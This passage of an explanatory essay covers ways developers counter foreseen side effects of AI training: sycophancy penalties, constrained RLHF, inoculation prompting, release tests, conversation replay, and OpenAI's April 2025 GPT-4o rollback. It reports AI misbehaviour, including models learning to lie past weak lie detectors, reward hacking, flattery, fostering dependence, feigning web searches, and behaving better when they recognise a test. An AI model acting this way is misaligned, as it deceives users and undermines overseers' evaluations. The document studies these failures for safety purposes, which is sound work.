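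They tested the adjusted reward with best-of-N selection. Another model wrote up to 32 pieces of feedback on each of 300 poems, and they selected the piece with the highest reward. They then measured how much more often the feedback became more positive when the user claimed to like the poem than when the user claimed to dislike it. As the number of candidates grew, this gap widened with the original reward and narrowed with the adjusted one.

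Papadatos and Freedman only selected among finished responses, so the model that wrote them could not learn phrasings that the probe would miss. They also tested only feedback on poems, and left the trade-off between controlling sycophancy and preserving performance for later work.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained models against an imperfect lie detector. Their simulated raters usually preferred a lie to the truth if the detector missed the lie, and the truth if the detector caught it. When the training method let models try out their own responses, those trained with detectors that caught fewer than about 70% of lies ended up lying in most of their answers. A model trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies lied in only 8% of its answers.

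The second result is better than the simple calculation would suggest. Cundy and Gleave think that when the detector was good, the data contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn to reward them. A stronger KL penalty, combined with an honest starting model, also helped. They caution that larger reward models may learn this from fewer examples, so a detection rate that was adequate for their small models may be too low for commercial ones.

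### Setting a limit instead

A developer who sets a penalty has to work out how the model will respond to it. In the antibiotics example, keeping agreement down to 10% takes a penalty of about 2.4 at β = 1 but 1.7 at β = 2. The developer can instead specify the acceptable rate and have the training procedure adjust the penalty to meet it.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied this idea to chat assistants. They separated two judgements that raters usually have to combine. For each pair of responses, annotators ranked helpfulness and harmlessness independently. They also labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings, and trained a cost model on the other judgements to give harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. Training then maximises

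average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. The software alternates between two steps. It updates the assistant to increase reward minus λ times cost, and then adjusts λ, raising it if the assistant exceeds the limit and lowering it if there is room to spare.

In the idealised setting used earlier, with a perfect detector, a limit and a penalty give the same result. If the limit on agreement is 30%, λ settles at the value in Shapira and colleagues' formula. In practice, a limit has the advantage that λ adjusts as the model changes. λ can also fall once the assistant is safe enough, so training stops rewarding ever more cautious answers.

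Dai and colleagues first wrote the limit to apply to every response, but found this difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead. Harmless responses can then offset dangerous ones. If 95 responses each have a cost of −1 and five each have a cost of 10, the average is −0.45 and the assistant meets the limit with d = 0.

A limit on the overall rate of harmful conversations can miss harm concentrated in a small group of users. Williams and colleagues showed that a model could learn to target a susceptible 2% of simulated users. If the model harmed all of them and nobody else, it would still satisfy a 3% limit on harmful conversations. A developer who foresees harm to a small group therefore needs a separate limit for that group.

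Later work has made the limit more reliable in several ways. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train under a deliberately cautious limit and then test the result on prompts they have held back. With a limit of zero, the model passes only if

average cost + t × s/√m ≤ 0

where m is the number of test responses, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t depends on the required confidence. Suppose the average cost is −0.05 and s is 1. At 95% confidence, 400 responses give an upper bound of about +0.03, so the model fails although its average is below zero. About 1,100 responses with the same average would be enough to pass it. If the model fails, the procedure returns no model at all, and the developer can keep the old one.

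This guarantee covers only the cost model's scores on prompts like those in the test. If the cost model overlooks a form of harm, a larger test will only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends constrained training to interactions that continue indefinitely, which is closer to how people use a companion app. It removes the separately trained reward model and proves that its algorithms converge. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every version of the model that runs during training to stay within the limit, including those used only to gather feedback. This matters when a company trains on live users, because an experimental version could harm them even if the final model is safe.

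### Removing the incentive

Penalties and limits both need a score for the harm, and sometimes nobody can write a good one. A company may be unable to say which political opinions its users should hold, but still not want its recommender to change those opinions to get more clicks. Farquhar and colleagues call this kind of variable "delicate" because it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Their path-specific objective avoids scoring the variable by calculating the reward as if the system's action had not affected it, which removes the instrumental control incentive.

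In one illustration, an agent earns reward for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The path-specific objective calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent does best by taking the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, and the objective gives it no reason to help them out.

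In the simpler version of the companion app example, where the developer trains on days of use, the soothing reply scored higher only because it made more users dependent. If the software scores both replies as if 10% of users became dependent, which is the rate under the candid reply, the scores are equal and training doesn't favor either one.

In the other version, pleased users also came back on two extra days. With dependence held at 10%, the soothing reply still scores higher than the candid one, at 7.2 days compared with 6.8, and 30% of the users who receive it still become dependent.

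The change weakens the pressure toward soothing replies by reducing the gap between the replies from 3.6 days to 0.4. If the model starts with an even split and trains at β = 1, the share of soothing replies rises to 60% instead of 97%. Dependence rises from 20% of users to 22% instead of about 29%. The remaining increase is a by-product of the developer's intended goal of pleasing people.

A simulation by Farquhar and colleagues shows the same pattern. Recommenders earned reward for clicks, and simulated users became more interested in the topics they saw. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. They did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

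The method also requires a causal model, because the developer has to estimate what the user's state would have been under some default behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, assuming a rule for how the state normally changes, or freezing the state at its current value. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot identify the effect they want to optimise, so the estimate depends on assumptions about the user. Often the developer can get part of the benefit more easily by choosing a metric that the delicate variable cannot affect, such as a rating of a single message instead of visits over a month.

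Impact measures are an older approach, designed for agents, that penalises changes to the environment whether or not they earn reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discussed the idea in 2016 as a way to stop a robot from knocking over a vase while doing its task. By 2020, Turner and colleagues were penalising agents for changing their own ability to achieve other goals, and Krakovna and colleagues were rewarding agents for keeping future tasks possible. Such measures need a baseline for comparison, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

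Penalties for changing the environment are better suited to a robot that might break a vase than to an assistant that talks with people. An assistant that explains why antibiotics don't work on colds changes the user's beliefs more than one that agrees with the user's plan to take them. A penalty on changing beliefs would therefore favour agreement.

### Asking for better feedback

Raters usually judge advice before they know how it turned out. In 2025 Liang and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which evaluators see a plausible outcome before rating the advice. A model simulates the outcome, so the developer doesn't have to wait for a real one. For example, a shopping assistant can please a customer by implying that a television has a feature it lacks. The customer may be satisfied right after the conversation, but probably wouldn't be after seeing what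 happens once they buy the television. In tests on shopping, restaurant and course advice, the method served users better than ordinary RLHF.

Hindsight helps only if the outcome reveals the mistake. A cold usually clears up within a week or two whatever the patient takes, so the user with the leftover antibiotics may look back and conclude that the drugs worked. Delaying ratings can also create an incentive to foster dependence, because a user who has become dependent on a companion app may rate it very highly a month later. Someone who can compare the user's life before and after they started using the app would be a better judge, but is much harder to find.

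Changing the instructions to raters may also help, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide suggestive evidence. In Chatbot Arena, where voters chose the answer they liked, the preference for agreeable responses was 7.8 points for low-stakes claims and 16.3 points for high-stakes claims. In HH-RLHF, where paid workers chose the more helpful response, the preference fell from 12.5 points for low-stakes claims to 2.9 for high-stakes claims. The datasets also differ in their conversations and raters, so the instructions may not explain the contrast. The researchers recommend more representative groups of raters and sampling designed for diversity, but they did not test either remedy.

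They also suggest reweighting existing data by whether users' claims are true. Suppose four in five claims in a dataset are true, and raters prefer the agreeing response 80% of the time when the user is right and 40% when the user is wrong. A reward model that can't tell true claims from false ones learns that people prefer agreement 72% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.9 between agreeing and disagreeing responses. Giving true and false claims equal weight reduces the preference to 60% and the gap to about 0.4.

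If false claims get three-quarters of the weight, the gap disappears, but the reward model then scores agreement no higher than disagreement, even when the user is right. Reweighting can remove a crude bias towards agreement, but it can't replace a reward model that distinguishes true claims from false ones.

Removing obvious flattery from the data is also not enough. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that neutral preference data can still pass on a habit of giving in to users, depending on which model generated the responses. A developer who buys or generates such data should test the model that wrote it for this habit.

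When a language model rates the responses, the developer can correct its rubric directly. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, inappropriate agreement differed most between opposite rubrics for supportiveness, by almost 6 points. The rubric favouring supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views" and penalised those that challenged the user's position. A better rubric could reward the assistant for acknowledging users' feelings while correcting their mistaken beliefs.

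### Prompts that contain a bad habit

Sometimes a developer can't remove the bad behaviour from the training data, or can't do so without losing something useful. Inoculation prompting, which two groups of researchers described in 2025, changes the training prompts instead. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes that instruction before people use the model.

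Tan and colleagues trained a model on responses that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts said that the assistant always speaks Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once that instruction was removed. This is probably because the instruction already makes the model answer in Spanish, so training does less to change how the model behaves without it.

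Wichers and colleagues used the method against more serious habits, including sycophancy and writing code that passes the given tests but doesn't solve the problem. They found that it reduced these habits without much loss of the skill they wanted to teach. The method worked better when the added instruction was good at eliciting the behaviour before training.

When an assistant learns from flattering examples, developers might add the instruction "Agree with the user, even if they are wrong" during training. In a study of reward hacking, MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model that cheating was acceptable in its training environment. The model still cheated there, but it showed much less of the wider misconduct that otherwise followed.

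Inoculation mainly limited how far the cheating spread, and the cheating itself still earned reward. The model may cheat again if a user later gives it a similar instruction. Developers also have to identify a behavior before they can write an instruction about it, so the method suits foreseen side effects and may do nothing about unforeseen ones.

### What developers write down

OpenAI and Anthropic train their models using published documents that describe how the models should behave. These documents are a natural place to name unwanted effects. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to be sycophantic and not to change the facts in an answer to suit how a user phrases the question. It also asked agents to minimize unexpected side effects, to tell the user about them, and to make actions easy to reverse where reasonable.

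In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter people or cultivate engagement or reliance that they would not endorse on reflection. Anthropic also discusses traits that it does not deliberately shape but leaves to the training data and the way the model generalises. It does not assume that such traits are safer or more authentic, and it accepts that inaction is also a choice it is responsible for. This makes it harder for the company to treat a foreseen effect as something that merely happened during training.

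Naming an effect doesn't guarantee that training will prevent it. OpenAI included a rule against sycophancy in the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, two months before it released an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o. A written rule influences a model only through the examples, rubrics and reward weights that developers derive from it, and a strong reward for thumbs-up clicks can outweigh the rule.

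### The cost of correcting too much

An assistant that never changed its answer when users disagreed would score perfectly on most tests of sycophancy, but it would also reject users' valid corrections. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found signs of this trade-off in current models. They gave models multiple-choice questions along with a claim that contradicted the model's own answer, attributed either to the user or to a reliable source such as a textbook. In half the questions, the model's answer was wrong and the claim was right.

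| | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the reliable source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic, but it ignored the reliable source most of the time. Sonnet 5 distinguished more sharply between the two but followed users much too readily. A team that looked only at the first column would choose Opus 5 and miss this tradeoff.

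The researchers then tried to reduce sycophancy with instructions and, in two open models, by altering the network's internal activity. Models that followed users less also followed reliable sources less, and the two declines were closely correlated (0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open ones). In another experiment, removing a tiny set of weights reduced sycophancy and left other abilities largely intact, but again weakened the response to reliable corrections. None of these remedies was a training penalty, so a penalty may affect the response to reliable sources by a different amount, but developers still have good reason to check for this side effect.

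Errors in identifying false beliefs make the problem worse. Suppose nine in ten claims from users are true, and the classifier mislabels 10% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Out of 100 claims, it would label nine true ones and nine false ones as false. The user would therefore be right in half of the prompts where training penalises agreement.

The agreement detector can similarly mistake gentle corrections for agreement. Suppose it catches all agreement in the antibiotics example but also flags a tenth of the corrections, perhaps because those begin with sympathy. At β = 2 with a penalty of 1, the flagged corrections fall from 7% of responses to about 1%. Agreement stays close to 30%, but the assistant becomes blunter for no benefit.

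To limit these side effects, a developer can score both inappropriate agreement and inappropriate pushback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader records strong challenges to valid claims as inappropriate pushback, but these don't count towards the rate of inappropriate agreement. A team that used only that rate as a penalty would therefore not penalise the model for contradicting users who are right. The team should also reward the model for accepting good corrections, using prompts that differ only in whether the facts or evidence support the user.

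Training a model to examine claims may reduce sycophancy more than training it to resist them. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that training a model's reasoning reduced sycophancy more than supervised fine-tuning did. Prompting models to reason step by step without this training often made sycophancy worse, so the benefit came from what training rewarded in the reasoning rather than from longer answers.

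### Matching the method to the effect

Developers should often combine these methods. For example, a companion app could use a path-specific objective to remove the reward for dependence and a limit to control any dependence that remains.

| Foreseen side effect | Method to try first | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident guessing | Deduct marks for wrong answers | Questions with known answers | Too large a deduction favours "I don't know" |
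| Agreement with false beliefs that earns reward | Penalty on agreement, paired with a reward for accepting valid corrections | Reliable detection of both agreement and false beliefs | Training favours the forms the detector misses |
| Dangerous advice with a maximum tolerable rate | Limit on harm, with separate limits for vulnerable groups | A cost model and enough test data | A safe average can hide severe or concentrated harm |
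| Dependence or changed opinions that raise the metric | Path-specific objective, or a metric these changes cannot affect | A causal model and a sensible default | The harm may continue as a by-product |
| Advice that pleases now and disappoints later | Hindsight ratings | Outcomes that reveal whether the advice was good | Misleading outcomes, or users whose later judgement the system has affected |
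| Flattery learned from examples or rubrics | Better examples, reweighted data and rewritten rubrics | Labels for whether users' claims are valid | Neutral data can still pass on the habit |
| A bad habit that the developer cannot remove from the training data | Inoculation prompting | A clear description of the habit | Similar instructions may bring the habit back |
| Damage to things the agent's task does not mention | Impact measure | A baseline for comparison | It also penalises changes the user wants |

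## How can tests and monitoring catch side effects?

After changing the training objective, a developer still has to check whether the change worked, and the usual checks can miss a side effect that users enjoy. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had scored well on tests and pleased the people who tried it. Three days later OpenAI began withdrawing the update because it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions.

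### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published its own account a week after the release. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably increased sycophancy further.

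Each change had looked beneficial on its own. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main reward includes a penalty of 1 for agreeing with a false belief, and training at β = 2 reduces agreement from 30% of responses to 5%. Three changes each reduce that penalty by 0.4. Any one of them alone raises agreement to 11%, which a team might accept. Together, they turn the penalty into a reward of 0.2 and raise agreement to 39%. Adding the three separate increases would have predicted only about 23%.

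OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model, which run on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on direct harm by malicious users. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version, judging by thumbs-up rates, preferences and usage. Some experienced staff who chatted with the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy.

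OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a few people's unease. It launched because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

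In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change would help with flattery that users tire of, but not with dependence that they value. In a later, fuller account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and clearer notes on each update's known limitations.

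### What the New York Times reported

The company's account leaves out much of what employees later told reporters. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

Four employees said that the version that won the A/B test, called HH internally, had made users more likely to come back each day. By then the rate of return had become an important measure for the product team. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH felt off. It prolonged conversations too readily and validated users in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

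This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal review.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was itself one of the updates that chief executive Sam Altman called too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. A test that only compared a new model with the previous one would have used an already sycophantic model as its baseline.

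In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less. Some users found it cold. Four employees said that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo included a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said that the company builds ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals, and that it tracks whether they return because this shows the product is useful. It is reasonable to track return visits for this purpose, but users also come back when they have become dependent on the product.

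The reporting supports the claim that return visits influenced which finished version OpenAI released, but it doesn't establish that the company trained GPT-4o to maximise them. The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, goes further and describes a chatbot optimised specifically for interaction.

Some staff had worried about this kind of harm for years. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, was alarmed that people in fragile mental health were relying on Replika, a companion app built on the company's technology. She told the reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

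### Users approve of some harms

The A/B test would probably have had the same result even if every user had rated HH honestly, because user approval can't be used to detect a harm that users approve of. Recruiting more users would only measure their approval more precisely.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week of December 2025. They looked for three ways an assistant could disempower someone: distorting the person's beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgement with its own, or taking over decisions and actions that ought to express their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone later believed or did, so they mainly rated each conversation's potential for these harms.

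A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a mild case rated as moderate still counts as agreement.

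Severe potential for distorting reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In these cases the assistant might confirm a user's belief that government agents were stalking them, or that they were a prophet. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. Since software made up about 40% of all conversations, an overall average understates the risk in topics like relationships.

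The team then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. But when users had acted on the assistant's advice in ways that didn't reflect their values, often saying that they regretted it, they gave a thumbs-up much less often than average. Users seem to have lowered their ratings only when they noticed the harm.

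The ratings are limited evidence because they apply to whole conversations, come only from users who chose to rate, and don't show how the same users would have rated a better reply. They still suggest that training on thumbs-up data would reinforce the wrong behavior in these conversations.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies and used the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 responses to each. Choosing from more responses barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The reward model favoured such replies less than users' raw ratings did, but it would have done little to counteract the effect of those ratings.

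### Designing a test that can block a release

Before training starts, the team that plans to reward its assistant for thumbs-up clicks can list the likely effects of this decision and write a test for each. The limits in this plan are invented, but a real plan needs limits too.

| Expected effect | Test | The team stops the release if |
|---|---|---|
| More agreement with false beliefs | 1,500 prompts with invalid claims, with and without a user profile | The model endorses more than 5% of the claims, or 2 points more than the previous version did |
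| Rejection of users who are right | The same prompts, rewritten so that the claims are valid | The model accepts fewer than 95% of the claims |
| Encouragement of dependence | 40-turn conversations with simulated lonely users | The model discourages contact with friends in more than 1% of conversations |
| Validation of delusions | 40-turn conversations with simulated users who show signs of psychosis | Clinicians judge more than 1% of conversations unsafe |

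The first row sets both a relative limit and an absolute one. The relative limit shows what the new training has changed, and the absolute one protects against a poor starting point, such as OpenAI's March version. More prompts let the team detect smaller changes. With 1,500 prompts for each version, the team has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 5% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 3% to 4% with the same reliability takes about 5,300 prompts for each version.

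The second row guards against correcting too much, and a grader like Meta's can score both rows.

Long conversations need their own tests because small risks accumulate. If a model has a 99% chance of answering safely on each turn and its errors are independent, it has only a 67% chance of getting through 40 turns without a mistake. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Sharma and colleagues found that most conversations with potential for distorting reality worsened over time because users built new claims on each confirmation. After a lawsuit in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations.

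Tests need simulated vulnerable users because a model can learn to single out a small group, as it did in the 2024 experiment with simulated feedback. Developers have to include the cues a model could use to identify that group, such as stored facts about the user, and report the results for each group separately.

The team should set the limits before it sees any results. OpenAI already had favourable A/B figures when it considered its testers' doubts, and by its own account it reviewed general behaviour less formally than recognised safety risks. The team also needs a rule for doubts that nobody has measured yet. For example, if two testers independently report the same concern, the team could hold the release until someone has written a test for it.

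### How many conversations a rare harm requires

Some harms are too rare for a test of ordinary size. If an effect appears in a fraction p of conversations, then n random conversations will all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one sighting, the team needs

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

A team needs about 30,000 test conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing an effect that occurs in 1 of 10,000. A test of 1,000 would miss it nine times out of ten. In a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations, the same effect would occur about 10,000 times a day. If a team finds no cases in 30,000 conversations, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000.

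OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of distress or attachment, and how much an October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced undesired responses to them. The column for the hard tests compares the failure rates of the updated and previous models.

| Sign in the conversation | Users in a week | Messages | Fall in failures, hard tests | Fall in failures, real use |
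|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 73% → 8%, a fall of 89% | 65% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 23% → 9%, a fall of 61% | 65% |
| Emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% → 3%, a fall of 94% | About 80% |

With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people. These rates measure distress among users, which ChatGPT may or may not have contributed to. Harmful replies are rarer. A random sample of 30,000 messages would contain about three with signs of psychosis or mania. If the model answered one in ten of those badly, there would be one bad reply per 100,000 messages. The team would then need to sample about 300,000 messages to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

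Measuring an improvement takes far more messages. The team needs about 435 of these messages for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in bad replies from 10% to 5%. To find that many, it would have to draw more than four million random messages per version.

Developers therefore collect or write difficult cases. OpenAI used more than 1,000 for each category. It also asked clinicians to judge responses, though pairs of clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI built its new tests for emotional reliance and mental health around cases that its existing models did not handle well. Models fail much more often on such tests than in ordinary use.

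Hard tests can also make the improvement look larger. In two of the three categories, failures fell further on the hard tests than in OpenAI's estimate for real use. One possible reason is that tests built from one model's failures tend to make the next model look good. OpenAI also used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance. The estimates for real use are uncertain too, so the gap might partly be measurement error.

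Published summaries of new models often give less detail than this. In a 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8 on tests that include user wellbeing. Anthropic gives similar assessments of Sonnet 5 and, in two other 2026 cards, of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Yet Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that Sonnet 5 deferred to users' answers far more often than Opus 5 did, so a general assessment of wellbeing cannot replace a measurement of sycophancy.

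A test that counts only policy violations as failures will miss a reply that follows every rule but leaves a lonely person more isolated. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, saw no improvement in OpenAI's mental-health scores for that model, and objected that the scores measure whether a response breaks the company's policy rather than whether it helps or harms the user.

### Replaying real conversations

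Hard tests show whether a model has improved on known problems, but not how often those problems will occur. To estimate this before release, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used conversations from a model already in use (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded these replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looked for new ones. After the release, the team ran the same graders on real traffic to check the forecasts.

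The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving users about the use of tools. The team froze its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, although it had updated the method after that model's release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual hard prompts.

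Replay did less well against a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. It did better when rates changed substantially, and those are the changes developers most need to catch before release. Replay's worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched. The real rate was 21 times the predicted one, mainly because the test environment differed from the real product.

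Replayed conversations also rarely look like tests, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would with a customer. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled about 5% of both real and replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of traditional test cases.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and online services. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage the test was meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, giving it access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool use. When a judge had to pick the real run from a pair of one real and one imitated run, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

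Replay is particularly weak at catching side effects that develop over time, because the new model writes only one reply, to a user who has been talking to the old model. The test can show that the new companion app takes a user's side against her sister more often, but not that she then stops phoning her sister or opens the app every evening.

Replay can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimate how often a model fails by using a less safe variant of it, in which the failures are common. They needed about a thirtieth as many samples as random testing. If the same saving held for an effect that occurs once in a million conversations, developers would need about 100,000 conversations instead of the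 3 million required by the formula. Their results come from one small model, Qwen 3 4B.

Outside researchers can't access private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but perhaps not for other companies' models, since the conversations came from ChatGPT users.

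### When a test becomes a target

A test loses some of its value once a team uses it to choose between models. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the April update, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and then compared those versions in the A/B test. This is best-of-N selection applied to whole models, with users' approval as the final score.

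Choosing the version with the best test score also favors versions that got lucky. Suppose a team trains 20 versions that all agree inappropriately 5% of the time and tests each on 500 prompts. The scores will differ by chance, and the best version will typically score about 3.2%. The team will think it has reduced sycophancy by about a third, but that version would score about 5% on a fresh set of prompts.

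A held-out test should use prompts that the training team hasn't seen and a grader that had no part in the reward. New prompts correct for scores that were good by chance, but if the release test uses the same detector as the training penalty, it will miss the same kinds of side effects. Ideally, people outside the training team would write the test.

The team also has to limit how often it uses the held-out test. If an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the team submits ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. After a failure, the team should use its ordinary tests to look for the cause and save a new held-out set for the next candidate.

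### Monitoring after release

Even a good held-out test covers only the problems its authors thought of, in a limited number of conversations. A gradual release reaches far more people. If a company with 800 million weekly users gives a new version to 1% of them, an effect on 1 in 10,000 users will reach about 800 people in the first week. That is enough to measure, but every case the company finds is a harm that has already happened. Gradual release therefore makes sense for finding effects that pre-release tests could not find, but not as a replacement for those tests.

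Monitoring can also miss a side effect because developers aren't searching for it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company has since begun to search for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

Such searches produce many false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 99% of messages with signs of psychosis and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. If 1 message in 10,000 shows such signs, the detector will flag about 11 messages in every 10,000, and about 10 of them will be false alarms. The flagged messages need a second, more careful review before anyone counts cases or contacts a user.

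Complaints are quicker, but like approval ratings, they can miss side effects that users enjoy. OpenAI withdrew HH within days because its flattery was so blatant that users mocked it. The milder March version stayed in use, although Altman and other company leaders had been receiving emails since March from people who were delighted with ChatGPT and believed that it understood them as no one else did.

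A slow change is difficult to explain without a comparison group. Among Claude conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues saw the share of potentially disempowering ones rise during 2025, most sharply around June. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new models, but the users who gave ratings may also have changed, or become more willing to talk about their problems. The researchers could not separate these causes. If a developer keeps a small random group of users on the old version for several months, changes in the user population affect both groups equally, so any remaining difference between the groups suggests that the new model is the cause.

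Someone also has to act on what monitoring finds. In a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The safety researchers thought of prompting people to take a break during very long sessions, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed. OpenAI took up the idea only months later, after reports of severe harm to some users. The doubts had some basis, since unhappiness may lead people to use chatbots more. But a break reminder is easy to add and remove, so OpenAI needed much less evidence to try one than it would have needed to withdraw a model.

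## Does it excuse a developer that the harm was foreseen but not intended?

Once tests or monitoring show a developer that its product harms some users, the developer can no longer claim ignorance, but it can still claim that it didn't intend the harm. Philosophers have long debated how far lack of intent excuses foreseen harm, mostly using examples from war and medicine. Even those who think intention matters a great deal do not accept lack of intent as a sufficient excuse.

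### The doctrine of double effect

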